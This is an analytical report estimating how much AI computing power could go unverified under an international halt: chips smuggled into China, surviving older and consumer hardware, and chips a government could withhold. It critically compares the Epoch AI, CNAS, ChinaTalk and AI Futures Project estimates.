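| 80% | 350,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e |

After the discounts, moving from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, and this accounts for most of the published range on the diversion side, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million. (All the ranges that Epoch AI gives for its totals are 90% intervals.)

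The table includes 60% because Epoch AI describes its assumption about the detection rate in two ways. The main text gives a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, while a note gives a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10 to 60%. The note is probably closer to what the simulation used. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can vary by large multiples, has its median at the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, which is 24.5% for 10 to 60% and 28.3% for 10 to 80%. The discrepancy changes the low end of the estimate by about 60,000 H100e and has little effect on the middle.

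A larger uncertainty is whether Megaspeed diverted chips, which is unproven. At a detection rate of 25%, the simple calculation gives about 430,000 H100e if the company diverted nothing and about 790,000 if it diverted all 50,000 chips. The difference of some 360,000 H100e is more than three times the computing power of the missing chips, because the calculation assumes that other smugglers moved three undetected chips for each one found.

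Epoch AI also states its conclusion more confidently than its figures support. It says smugglers almost certainly moved more than 300,000 H100e into China, but the interval for the diversion-side estimate starts at 180,000. If the results are roughly lognormal, about a fifth of them fall below 300,000. Undetected smuggling raises the total above the known cases, but false allegations and failed deliveries lower it, and when the detection rate is high, they can lower it by more than undetected smuggling raises it.

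The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. The evidence on sellers comes mainly from two newspaper investigations in 2024. The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, a wider range because journalists published fewer counts that year. It assumes sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, and allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US had stopped exports of the H20 to China. One reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips during that period.

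The middle of the 2024 range is about 75 sellers, and the middle of the sales range, again on a lognormal scale, is about 1,560 chips per seller, which gives 117,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and end users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the figure to about 143,000 for the year. The low ends of the two ranges, 38 sellers with 204 chips each, would give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends, 150 sellers with 12,000 each, would give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the interviews do little to narrow the range between them. Over both years, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

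### Why the combined figure is higher than expected

Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion, where some cases come with specific quantities. Averaging the medians with those weights (530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for the other estimate) would give a figure below their midpoint of 615,000. The published median is 660,000 because Epoch AI averages the individual simulation results instead of the medians.

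Averaging two estimates can produce a higher median than either has alone. Suppose two independent estimates each have three equally likely results, 300, 600 and 1,500, so each has a median of 600. The nine equally likely pairs of results have averages of 300, 450, 450, 600, 900, 900, 1,050, 1,050 and 1,500, with a median of 900. The median rises because a very high result raises an average much more than a low result reduces it. Epoch AI's distributions are skewed in the same way, and it acknowledges that averaging raises the median.

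Averaging also narrows the range, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This is reasonable if the errors on the two sides are independent, since they would then often offset each other. But five of the cases appear on both sides, and the chips that the Financial Times reported may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment.

Instead of averaging the two sides, each simulation could pick one at random. The median would then lie between 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, the lower limit between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper limit between 1.6 and 2.3 million. The low end of 290,000 therefore depends on averaging the two sides, and neither side supports it alone. A verifier who wants a cautious range would do better with about 200,000 to 2 million H100e.

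### Three estimates with shared evidence

Two other estimates seem to provide confirmation. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives a total of 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, mostly as Epoch AI compiled them.

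| Quantity | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
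| H100e, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Two of the H100e figures for 2024 describe the same 140,000 chips. CNAS assumed that about a third were the slower A100s, so Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate into 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumed that smugglers would choose the best chips available and counted each chip as one H100e. With the CNAS mix, ChinaTalk's total would have been about 415,000 H100e.

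For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk. It also estimates a higher average speed, 1.7 H100e per chip compared with 1.4, because it thinks more of the chips were Blackwells. The Financial Times report supports that view, as does the Supermicro indictment, in which prosecutors describe shipments of B200s from April 2025.

The three estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, and for 2025 it runs a similar simulation that adds the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case. In the resale part of its estimate, Epoch AI uses the CNAS range for the number of sellers in 2024 and generally follows the CNAS range for sales per seller. CNAS relied on press investigations from 2024, including reports of a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s and another order worth $103 million. Both orders are also on Epoch AI's list of cases.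 If the sellers in those reports exaggerated their business, all three estimates are too high.

The models' structure also has a common origin. CNAS simulated one route in which shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and another in which cloud companies buy in bulk and re-export some of the chips. IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China* had already included a separate estimate for a few cloud companies that act as fronts and buy large quantities directly from Nvidia or server makers.

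New evidence can also change these models' estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro charges and 312,000 afterwards. This single case raised the estimate by 30%, even though the simulation was supposed to allow for undiscovered cases.

ChinaTalk estimates that all the computing power available to China totals 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It compared this estimate with a separate calculation based on what Chinese AI companies need to train and run their models, which gave almost the same number. This agreement lends some support to the total, but it is weak evidence about the smuggled part, which makes up only 16% of it. Doubling the smuggled part would raise the total to about 3.3 million, still well inside the range.

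Listings on Chinese online marketplaces come closer to a separate check. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three sites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. A Chinese start-up founder had independently guessed that the country had more than 100,000. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. The listings could overstate the stock because several brokers might advertise the same servers, and some might advertise servers they hoped to obtain after finding a buyer.

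Customs records provide a check that does not rely on sellers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China. In September 2026, Epoch AI described the gap of about $3.2 billion as consistent with smuggling. At the dollars-to-H100e rate Epoch used for the Supermicro servers, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100e. If all the servers contained H100s at $28,200 per chip, it would represent about 113,000 H100e, ignoring the cost of the rest of each server.

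The customs gap doesn't prove smuggling, since some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips and the two countries may classify goods in transit differently. It may also include servers from the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases, so adding it to the known total could count them twice. But the gap covers only one country, yet exceeds 100,000 H100e. If most of it represents smuggled chips, totals near the bottom of the diversion range are harder to defend, because they would mean that few chips arrived by other routes.

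### How much the weak points matter

There is no direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It chose these over drug smuggling because chip smuggling leaves financial records, and because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. This reasoning is sensible and makes the value more plausible, but the value is still a guess. Measuring the rate would require a random sample of chip shipments that investigators had traced to their final location, and nobody has published one.

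A single detection rate also ignores that prosecutors are more likely to notice a scheme worth billions of dollars than a sale of twenty chips. Suppose prosecutors or journalists find 60% of the chips in large schemes and 5% of those in small deals. After Epoch AI's discounts, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases would then imply about 215,000 H100e in large schemes, and the ten smaller cases would imply about 480,000 in small deals. The total of about 700,000 is close to Epoch AI's estimate, but two-thirds of it would have moved in small quantities. A verifier would have to search for those chips very differently than if most had moved in large schemes.

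Greg Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, but the case appeared only after April 2026 and is missing from Epoch AI's list. If the $300 million worth of servers contained only H100s, at the $25,000 a chip implied by two entries on the list, they held about 12,000 chips. Those chips would add about 40% to the computing power in the list's ten smaller cases, but only 4% to the full list. The detection rate for deals under $1 billion was therefore probably low when Epoch AI drew up its list, though one case isn't enough to estimate it.

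In some smuggling cases, investigators may at first see no suspicious export. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation, which found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. Those chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia, and leasing them is not necessarily illegal. But a record of the first sale would list an American buyer for hardware that had gone abroad.

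The 282,000 H100e in known cases should stay in the estimate of untracked chips during a halt, because detecting a case only means learning of a deal, often long after the chips have moved on. Prosecutors know a lot about the Supermicro servers, for example, but a verifier would still have to find out which buildings they are in.

Double counting is a greater risk in the resale estimate than in the diversion estimate. The sales reported by the Financial Times probably overlap with the Supermicro servers, but Epoch AI uses the sales in its resale estimate and the servers in its diversion estimate, so it never adds them together. Within the diversion list, the five cases that come from sellers in China might involve chips that other entries already cover, but removing all five would subtract only about 9,000 H100e, or 3%. In the resale estimate, multiplying the number of sellers by their sales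 counts a server twice if one broker sells it to another, who then sells it to the user.

The Sharetronic invoices, which list 276 Supermicro servers and 32 from Dell, show how hard it is to avoid double counting. Only serial numbers would establish whether the Supermicro servers were part of the scheme in the indictment or came from someone else. Treating them as a new case could count about 2,200 chips twice, but leaving them out could miss the same number.

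A larger uncertainty is that some of the chips counted may never have reached China. The Singapore case involves servers worth $390 million, the same as the combined value of the Li Ming and Aperia entries on Epoch AI's list, which account for 15,600 H100e. Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that the authorities did not know for certain whether they had gone further. In the Supermicro case, assuming a 25% detection rate, counting only the $510 million worth of hardware that prosecutors explicitly say went to China would reduce the diversion estimate from about 600,000 to about 360,000 H100e.

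These corrections matter more for export control than for a halt. If a server disappeared from a Malaysian data centre and is now in a warehouse in Thailand, export controls may have kept it out of China, but a verifier still doesn't know where it is. Epoch AI set out to estimate the number of chips smuggled into China, which excludes such servers and is therefore smaller than the number of chips diverted worldwide.

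The evidence is also almost entirely about China. All five prosecutions in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* concern equipment bound for that country, and the marketplace searches covered only Chinese sites. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to other countries, but no comparable estimate exists for them, so a halt that covered every country would start without a figure for diversion outside China. China probably accounts for most of the trade, because it has large, well-funded AI companies and too few domestic chips.

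### What happened in 2026

None of the three estimates extends beyond the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's figures suggest a starting point for estimating later years. Smuggled computing power roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. The number of chips rose by only two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from faster chips. Even if smugglers moved no more chips in 2026 than in 2025, the computing power would have grown as Blackwells replaced older chips.

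Legal sales probably did little to reduce demand for smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the US government had licensed only about 75,000 older Nvidia chips for ten companies in China during 2026. Even if each were as fast as an H100, together they would equal less than a sixth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks was smuggled in 2025. Enforcement may have had more effect. Epoch AI suggested that the disruption of several large smuggling operations could reduce the flow. But the Commerce Department's new licence requirements for Southeast Asia took effect only in November, so they could have changed little before the end of the year.

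If smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2026, the same number Epoch AI estimates for 2025, and all were Blackwells, those chips would add 700,000 H100e. Half as many would add 350,000. The total at the end of 2026 would then be between 1 million and 1.4 million H100e. This range does not account for the uncertainty in the earlier years, which is much wider.

Court cases will not test these figures soon. Prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges more than two years after the alleged scheme began, and they arrested Lui nearly two years after his alleged server shipments ended. At that pace, many cases about 2026 shipments would not become public until 2028.

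## Older, second-hand and consumer hardware

Many chips drop out of the records legally, for example when a cloud company sells old servers to a dealer, a start-up closes and auctions its machines, or a university lab passes a server to another department. Most of these chips are Nvidia's A100, which began shipping in June 2020, or its predecessor, the V100. Gaming cards and phones also contain processors that could in principle train a model, but they differ so much from data-centre chips that they need a separate estimate.

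### How many A100s Nvidia sold

Epoch AI's sales figures begin in February 2022, so they omit the V100 and the A100's first twenty months. A rough estimate of how many A100s were sold therefore has to start from revenue. Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 and $38.9 billion in the following year. By January 2023 the H100 was bringing in much more revenue than the A100, and by September Nvidia described A100 sales as being at the "tail end".

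The estimate assumes a price of about $12,200 per chip, the middle of Epoch AI's range of $10,000 to $15,000. If the A100 and the A800, a version for China, brought in 85% of hardware revenue in the first of those years and 10% in the second, Nvidia would have sold about 760,000 in the first year and 310,000 in the second. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2022 works out at 74,000 A100s a month. Sales were growing, so half that rate is a reasonable guess for the average over the earlier twenty months, which adds roughly 700,000. The total is then about 1.8 million chips, or about 2.5 million if Nvidia had sold at the early-2022 rate from the start.

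There is no similar starting point for the V100, but one machine gives a sense of scale. Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the American supercomputer Summit ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about an eighth of the H100's speed, so Summit's V100s together equalled about 3,400 H100e. That is a tiny part of the world stock, but at half their peak speed Summit's V100s would complete 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in a week.

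### Faults and permanent losses

Estimates of how long GPUs last differ widely, partly because people count different events as failures. Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s for 60 days and had to restart the run more than 105 times, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on faults in AI clusters. A run can stop because a GPU dies, but also because of a software crash, a network fault or a GPU that works again after a reset. Counting every restart as a dead GPU would put Meta's losses at nearly two-thirds of the cluster a year.

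*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes such repairs at Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, using 855 days of error records. When a row of memory goes bad, the GPU can switch to a spare row. When the small processor that handles a GPU's control tasks stops responding, staff have to reboot the whole machine, which took 23 hours in one case. Staff replace a GPU if its memory repairs fail repeatedly. Machines with GPUs were available 99.5% of the time. The study counts errors, not how often GPUs failed permanently, but it does show how many faults an operator can fix.

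Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives an annual GPU failure rate of 9%, which it attributes to a Meta study of its Llama model. Meta blamed GPUs or their memory for 220 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, which is equivalent to 9% of the GPUs a year. Some of those GPUs presumably returned to service, so 9% is more suitable as a high estimate of permanent loss than as a middle one.

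The best long-term evidence comes from Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed its 18,688 GPUs, which ran for nearly seven years, and found that survival depended on how well the machine cooled them. Goedecke reads the study's charts as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled of Titan's stacked cages survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the coolest positions and just over 60% in the warmest, equivalent to losing about 1.7% and 8% a year.

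These figures need some caution. The higher cages did worse, and defects forced the laboratory to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once. Newer GPUs also draw more power. However, Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud division, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. That doesn't show that every chip survived, because Amazon could have replaced individual GPUs inside those servers.

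A much shorter estimate, three years at most, has weak support. Shilov reported it in Tom's Hardware, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces the quotation to a pseudonymous investor's post and suspects it came from a paid interview, where experts have a reason to sound certain.

Investors' arguments about chip lifetimes are more about money than about how long the chips keep working. Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia defends a life of four to six years. Companies can change the accounting life without changing the hardware, as Amazon did in January 2020 when it extended the accounting life of its servers from three years to four, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). A chip with a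 book value of zero can still train a model, and its owner has less reason to keep track of it.

### How many still work

To estimate the surviving stock, take the chips sold in each year, multiply by the share that has survived to today, add the results and convert the sum to H100e:

surviving H100e = sum over years of sale (chips sold × share surviving) × H100e per chip

With a constant annual loss rate, the share of chips remaining is (1 − annual loss rate) raised to the power of their age in years. If owners lose 5% of their A100s each year, about 774,000 of an initial 1 million remain after five years. At 0.315 H100e each, those equal about 245,000 H100e.

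The table applies the same calculation to the sales estimated above, as of the end of 2026. The 2% and 9% columns roughly match the lower and higher rates in the evidence on permanent loss. At 20% a year, half the chips would fail within about three years.

| Period of sale | Chips sold | Average age (years) | Left at 2% loss | Left at 5% | Left at 9% | Left at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
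| June 2020 to January 2022 | 700,000 | 5.5 | 630,000 | 530,000 | 420,000 | 210,000 |
| February 2022 to January 2023 | 760,000 | 4.5 | 690,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 | 280,000 |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | 310,000 | 3.5 | 290,000 | 260,000 | 220,000 | 140,000 |
| All three periods | 1,770,000 | | 1,610,000 | 1,390,000 | 1,140,000 | 630,000 |
| All three, in H100e | 560,000 | | 510,000 | 440,000 | 360,000 | 200,000 |

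At a 5% loss rate, the surviving A100s and A800s equal about 440,000 H100e, or roughly 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. Uncertainty about early sales affects this estimate about as much as the loss rate does. If Nvidia had sold 1.5 million A100s before February 2022 instead of 700,000, the survivors would equal about 630,000 H100e.

The constant rate is a simplification, since defective chips tend to fail early and old ones may wear out faster. The formula removes only chips that have failed or been destroyed. Retired chips that still work have to stay in the total, because owners often stop keeping records of chips once they retire them.

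### Where the survivors are

Apart from its own uncertainty, the estimate of 440,000 H100e is an upper limit on untracked A100s, because many of the chips are still in known data centres. The State of AI Report lists 16,000 in Meta's Research SuperCluster, 13,824 in the Italian supercomputer Leonardo and 7,168 in Perlmutter in California. Amazon's are presumably in its own buildings. Public counts can differ slightly. The report lists 440 A100s in Delta, while Cui and colleagues count 448, a difference of one eight-chip server.

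The five biggest American cloud and internet companies held 63 to 71% of all AI computing power in 2024 and 2025. If they hold the same share of the surviving A100s, everyone else's A100s amount to roughly 130,000 to 160,000 H100e. This figure includes smuggled A100s, so adding it to the smuggling estimate would count those chips twice.

Evidence on the second-hand market is thin. Goedecke says customers can still rent A100s easily, which suggests that cloud companies have not sold them all. These companies will have more reason to sell where electricity is scarce. According to figures Goedecke cites, a newer B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power, so a company with a fixed power supply could get two and a half times as much computing by switching. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in promoting the new Blackwell chips, said in March 2025 that once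 they were available, there were few circumstances in which the older Hopper chips were fine. Demand for Hoppers continued, however, and as of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on them, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

Hopper chips will eventually make this category much larger. Epoch AI found that chip designs from the V100 onwards trained leading models (those among the ten largest by training computation when they came out) for a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The H100 began shipping in late 2022, so it is reaching that age now. The H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by October 2025 have about ten times the computing power of all the surviving A100s. If cloud companies sell even a tenth of their Hoppers over the next few years, the second-hand market could receive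 as much computing power as all the surviving A100s have.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* relays a claim that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in giant data centres. If that share also held for computing power, the untraced 1.5% of a world stock of 40 million H100e would be 600,000 H100e. Old chips in small companies and laboratories would probably make up a larger share of that 600,000 than of the world stock.

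### What age costs a user

An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e by arithmetic speed, but training on old chips has other drawbacks. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for the server version of each chip.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 125 | 312 | 990 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 16 or 32 | 40 or 80 | 80 |
| Links to other GPUs in the server (gigabytes a second) | 300 | 600 | 900 |
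| Power (watts) | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| Power for the same 16-bit work (H100 = 1) | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1 |

Older chips need more power to do the same training. To match 100,000 H100s, which draw 70 megawatts, an operator would need about 317,000 A100s drawing 127 megawatts, or 792,000 V100s drawing 238 megawatts. Cooling and the rest of each server would add to all three figures. If the H100s trained in 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 doesn't support, the number of A100s needed would double, and they would draw about 3.6 times as much power as the H100s. The V100 also lacks bfloat16, a 16-bit format now common in training that handles a wider range of values, so its users have to rescale some numbers during training to keep them from rounding to zero.

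Memory is less of a problem than the table suggests. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, which fits on two H100s but requires four of the smaller A100s or five of the larger V100s. Training takes several times more memory than storage alone. But replacing H100s with A100s takes about three times as many chips, so total memory also roughly triples if the A100s are the 80-gigabyte version. The difficulty is dividing the model among more chips, which then have to exchange more data over slower links. Matching 1,000 H100s would take about 3,200 A100s, or 400 eight-chip servers instead of 125.

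A cluster of A100s would have about as many memory errors as a smaller cluster of H100s doing the same 16-bit work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that an H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, but it also does about 3.2 times the work. Replacing failed chips is harder for the A100s' owner, because Nvidia stopped making them in 2024. If 5% were lost each year, a cluster of 3,200 would need 160 replacements annually, which the owner would have to buy second-hand or take from other machines. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems would also need 5 to 20% more hardware than the work requires, to cover for machines that are down for repair.

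These costs make old chips unattractive to a company competing at the frontier. They would matter less to someone secretly training a less advanced model, who may have no legal way to buy anything better.

### Gaming and workstation cards

High-end gaming cards raise a harder question than old data-centre chips, because some are fast, cheap and still on sale. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines AI-relevant chips partly by a score that multiplies peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The minimum score is 4,000, which the A100 meets with 4,992 and the V100 misses with 2,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,300, so speed alone can't separate data-centre chips from gaming cards.

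IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* examines whether Chinese buyers could use consumer GPUs to get around export controls. It cites reports that Chinese workshops were already adding memory to gaming cards or reshaping them for use in servers, and that resellers were stockpiling them. It estimates that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035. A high-end consumer card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU, so it still provides more training speed for the money.

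IAPS expected that a well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. The buyer would have to overcome the limits of Nvidia's driver software, whose licence forbids using many of these cards in data centres. IAPS thought these problems manageable with substantial engineering effort. It concluded that the stockpile could train a model like GPT-4 quickly but would not keep up with the frontier. The second conclusion assumes that the frontier keeps moving, and if a halt stopped it, a hidden stockpile would no longer fall further behind.

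No good count of consumer gaming cards exists. Epoch AI leaves them out, partly because close to 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue comes from data-centre products, but revenue understates the cards' computing power. IAPS estimates that high-end gaming cards offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre chips. If that applied to all of the remaining tenth of Nvidia's revenue, the products in that tenth would have between a third and two-thirds of the combined peak speed of the data-centre chips sold over the same period. The true share must be lower, because that tenth includes car chips and weaker cards. Peak speed also overstates how well any of these products train AI models. Still, gaming cards may make up a far larger share of the world's computing power than of Nvidia's sales.

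Epoch AI also leaves out the L40, a weaker data-centre card that one analyst expected to earn Nvidia $2 to 3 billion in 2023. The estimate for H100s already includes L40 revenue, so a separate entry would count it twice.

### Phones and ordinary computers

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, released *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China would regulate AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Alexander argues that even the Chinese government could barely enlist so many devices, and could not do it secretly.

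The estimate depends heavily on the size of the model. Suppose people use 7 billion phones and computers, and a developer links 500 million of them, or about 7%. If the training run would otherwise need 300,000 H100s for six months, each device must do 1/1,700 of the work of an H100, or about 0.6 trillion operations a second. A recent phone's graphics processor peaks at roughly 1 to 2 trillion, so it would have to run at around half its peak day and night for six months, which is unrealistic for a device that runs on a battery, overheats and belongs to someone else. For a run a tenth as large, each device would need only 0.06 trillion operations a second, which leaves room for long idle periods and slow connections. The estimate that training would take 5 to 10% of devices is plausible for the smaller run but too low for the larger one.

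Memory is a further obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so one copy would fill the memory of 250 phones with 8 gigabytes each, and training would need more memory for its extra data. The devices would also have to exchange results over home and mobile connections. Alexander notes that the largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used dedicated AI chips.

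His conclusion is convincing for phones and ordinary laptops, but gaming computers are much faster than the average device. If a high-end gaming card trains a third as fast as an H100, 900,000 cards could in theory replace the 300,000 H100s in the example. Each card would do the work of more than 500 average devices. Buying 900,000 cards would be conspicuous, but much less so than taking over 500 million phones. Alexander's rule of thumb is that a device costing less than $40,000, the price of an H100, doesn't contain this type of chip. That is true, but a card costing a few thousand dollars could still do a third of the work.

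If production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level, the plan would limit sales through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

### What belongs in the count

A count of untracked chips should include working A100s and A800s that inspectors can't locate. The central estimate for the whole surviving stock of these chips is 440,000 H100e, with perhaps 130,000 to 160,000 of that outside the five largest companies. V100s add little to the world total, but a verifier should look for them where someone has collected thousands. High-end gaming and workstation cards should be counted separately, based on bulk purchases and on cards that workshops have modified for servers, because most of the others are in the homes and offices of people who will never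 connect them to a cluster. The count can leave out phones and ordinary computers unless consumer hardware becomes much more powerful or far more common.

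## Chips a government could hold back before a halt

A government could sign a halt and then declare fewer chips than its country has. Unlike smugglers, it would not have to hide the chips from domestic authorities. It would know where the chips were, or could order the owners to tell it, and it could start preparing long before inspectors arrived. A country with its own chip factories could also hold back chips that no foreign company had sold. The main published estimate is for China, although the United States has far more chips it could hide.

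### How a state could under-report

A verifier would compare each country's declaration with an outside estimate of its stock, so a government could hide roughly as many chips as the estimate's margin of error. ChinaTalk estimated the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the true figure were 2.8 million and China declared 2.3 million, the verifier would have no grounds for calling the declaration false, because it would fall within that range despite omitting half a million H100e.

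Chips that a company imported legally are the hardest to hide, because the manufacturer has a record of the sale. China discourages purchases of American chips but made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. To hide these chips, the owner would have to report them as broken or scrapped. Real losses might be between 2% and 9% a year, so an owner of a million chips who lost 2% and claimed 9% could hide 70,000 a year. A verifier could prevent this by asking to see the dead chips.

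Smuggled chips are easier to hold back, since the manufacturer's records show a buyer in another country. Chips made in China are even easier for the Chinese government to hold back, because all the records of their manufacture are also in China.

A government can only withhold chips it knows about. China's government probably knows a lot about the country's large data centres. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes the country's main policy for computing infrastructure, "East Data, West Compute", as a national programme conceived in 2020. The government probably knows much less about servers that private companies bought from smugglers. It could order a secret census, but some staff at each company it asked would then know that a second, unpublished list existed.

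China's armed forces already have chips, at sites that foreign inspectors would have the most trouble entering. WireScreen, a business-intelligence company, examined 3,800 Chinese procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found about 500 instances of military units seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. The units' work included war games, cyberattacks and simulations of nuclear explosions. Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records show.

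The size of the contracts supports Nvidia's point. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found an average value of about $250,000 among contracts that Nvidia's Chinese partner companies had won from military-linked institutions and blacklisted universities. That would buy around eight chips at $30,000 each, or one server. If all 500 military requests were that size and led to deliveries, they would account for about 4,000 chips.

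Four thousand chips could not train a frontier model, but they could be used to violate a strict halt. Even 4,000 A100s running at half their peak speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 19 days. Public records probably understate the armed forces' holdings, because secret purchases would not appear and some buyers' names are blacked out, which The Wire China says usually indicates a sensitive state-controlled body. The records could also overstate them, because winning a bid does not prove that the supplier delivered anything, and not every contract included Nvidia products.

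### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most detailed attempt to quantify withheld chips accompanies *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence. The plan is a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Its six authors present it as a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do. They discuss cheating in a supplement, *Covert AI Projects*.

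They assume that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. They then estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median estimate of the hidden project's computing power is about 1.5 million H100e, not accounting for the chance of discovery.

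In the branch of the scenario in which China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e out of a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, as one of the plan's authors explained in the AI Futures Project's online discussion. That is 0.25% of the world's computing power, a third of the median. About half of the world total would be used for AI research and development, so the hidden project would have about 0.5% as much computing power as the open projects used for research.

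The median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of 200 million, halfway between the interval's bounds of 0.1% and 1.4%. When a quantity can vary by large multiples, the median is normally closer to the low end. A lognormal distribution with the same interval would have a median of 0.37%, or about 750,000 H100e. Either the distribution has another shape, or the 1.5 million includes chips from sources other than the one-year diversion. The median is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two.

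How many chips these percentages represent depends heavily on the date, so the table applies them to four world totals. The last total would be about 340 million H100e at the start of 2029 if sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, as they have since 2024.

| World stock | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.75% | 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e (end of 2025) | 20,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 280,000 |
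| 40 million (September 2026) | 40,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 560,000 |
| 200 million (start of 2029, in the scenario) | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 340 million (start of 2029, at recent growth) | 340,000 | 850,000 | 2.6 million | 4.8 million |

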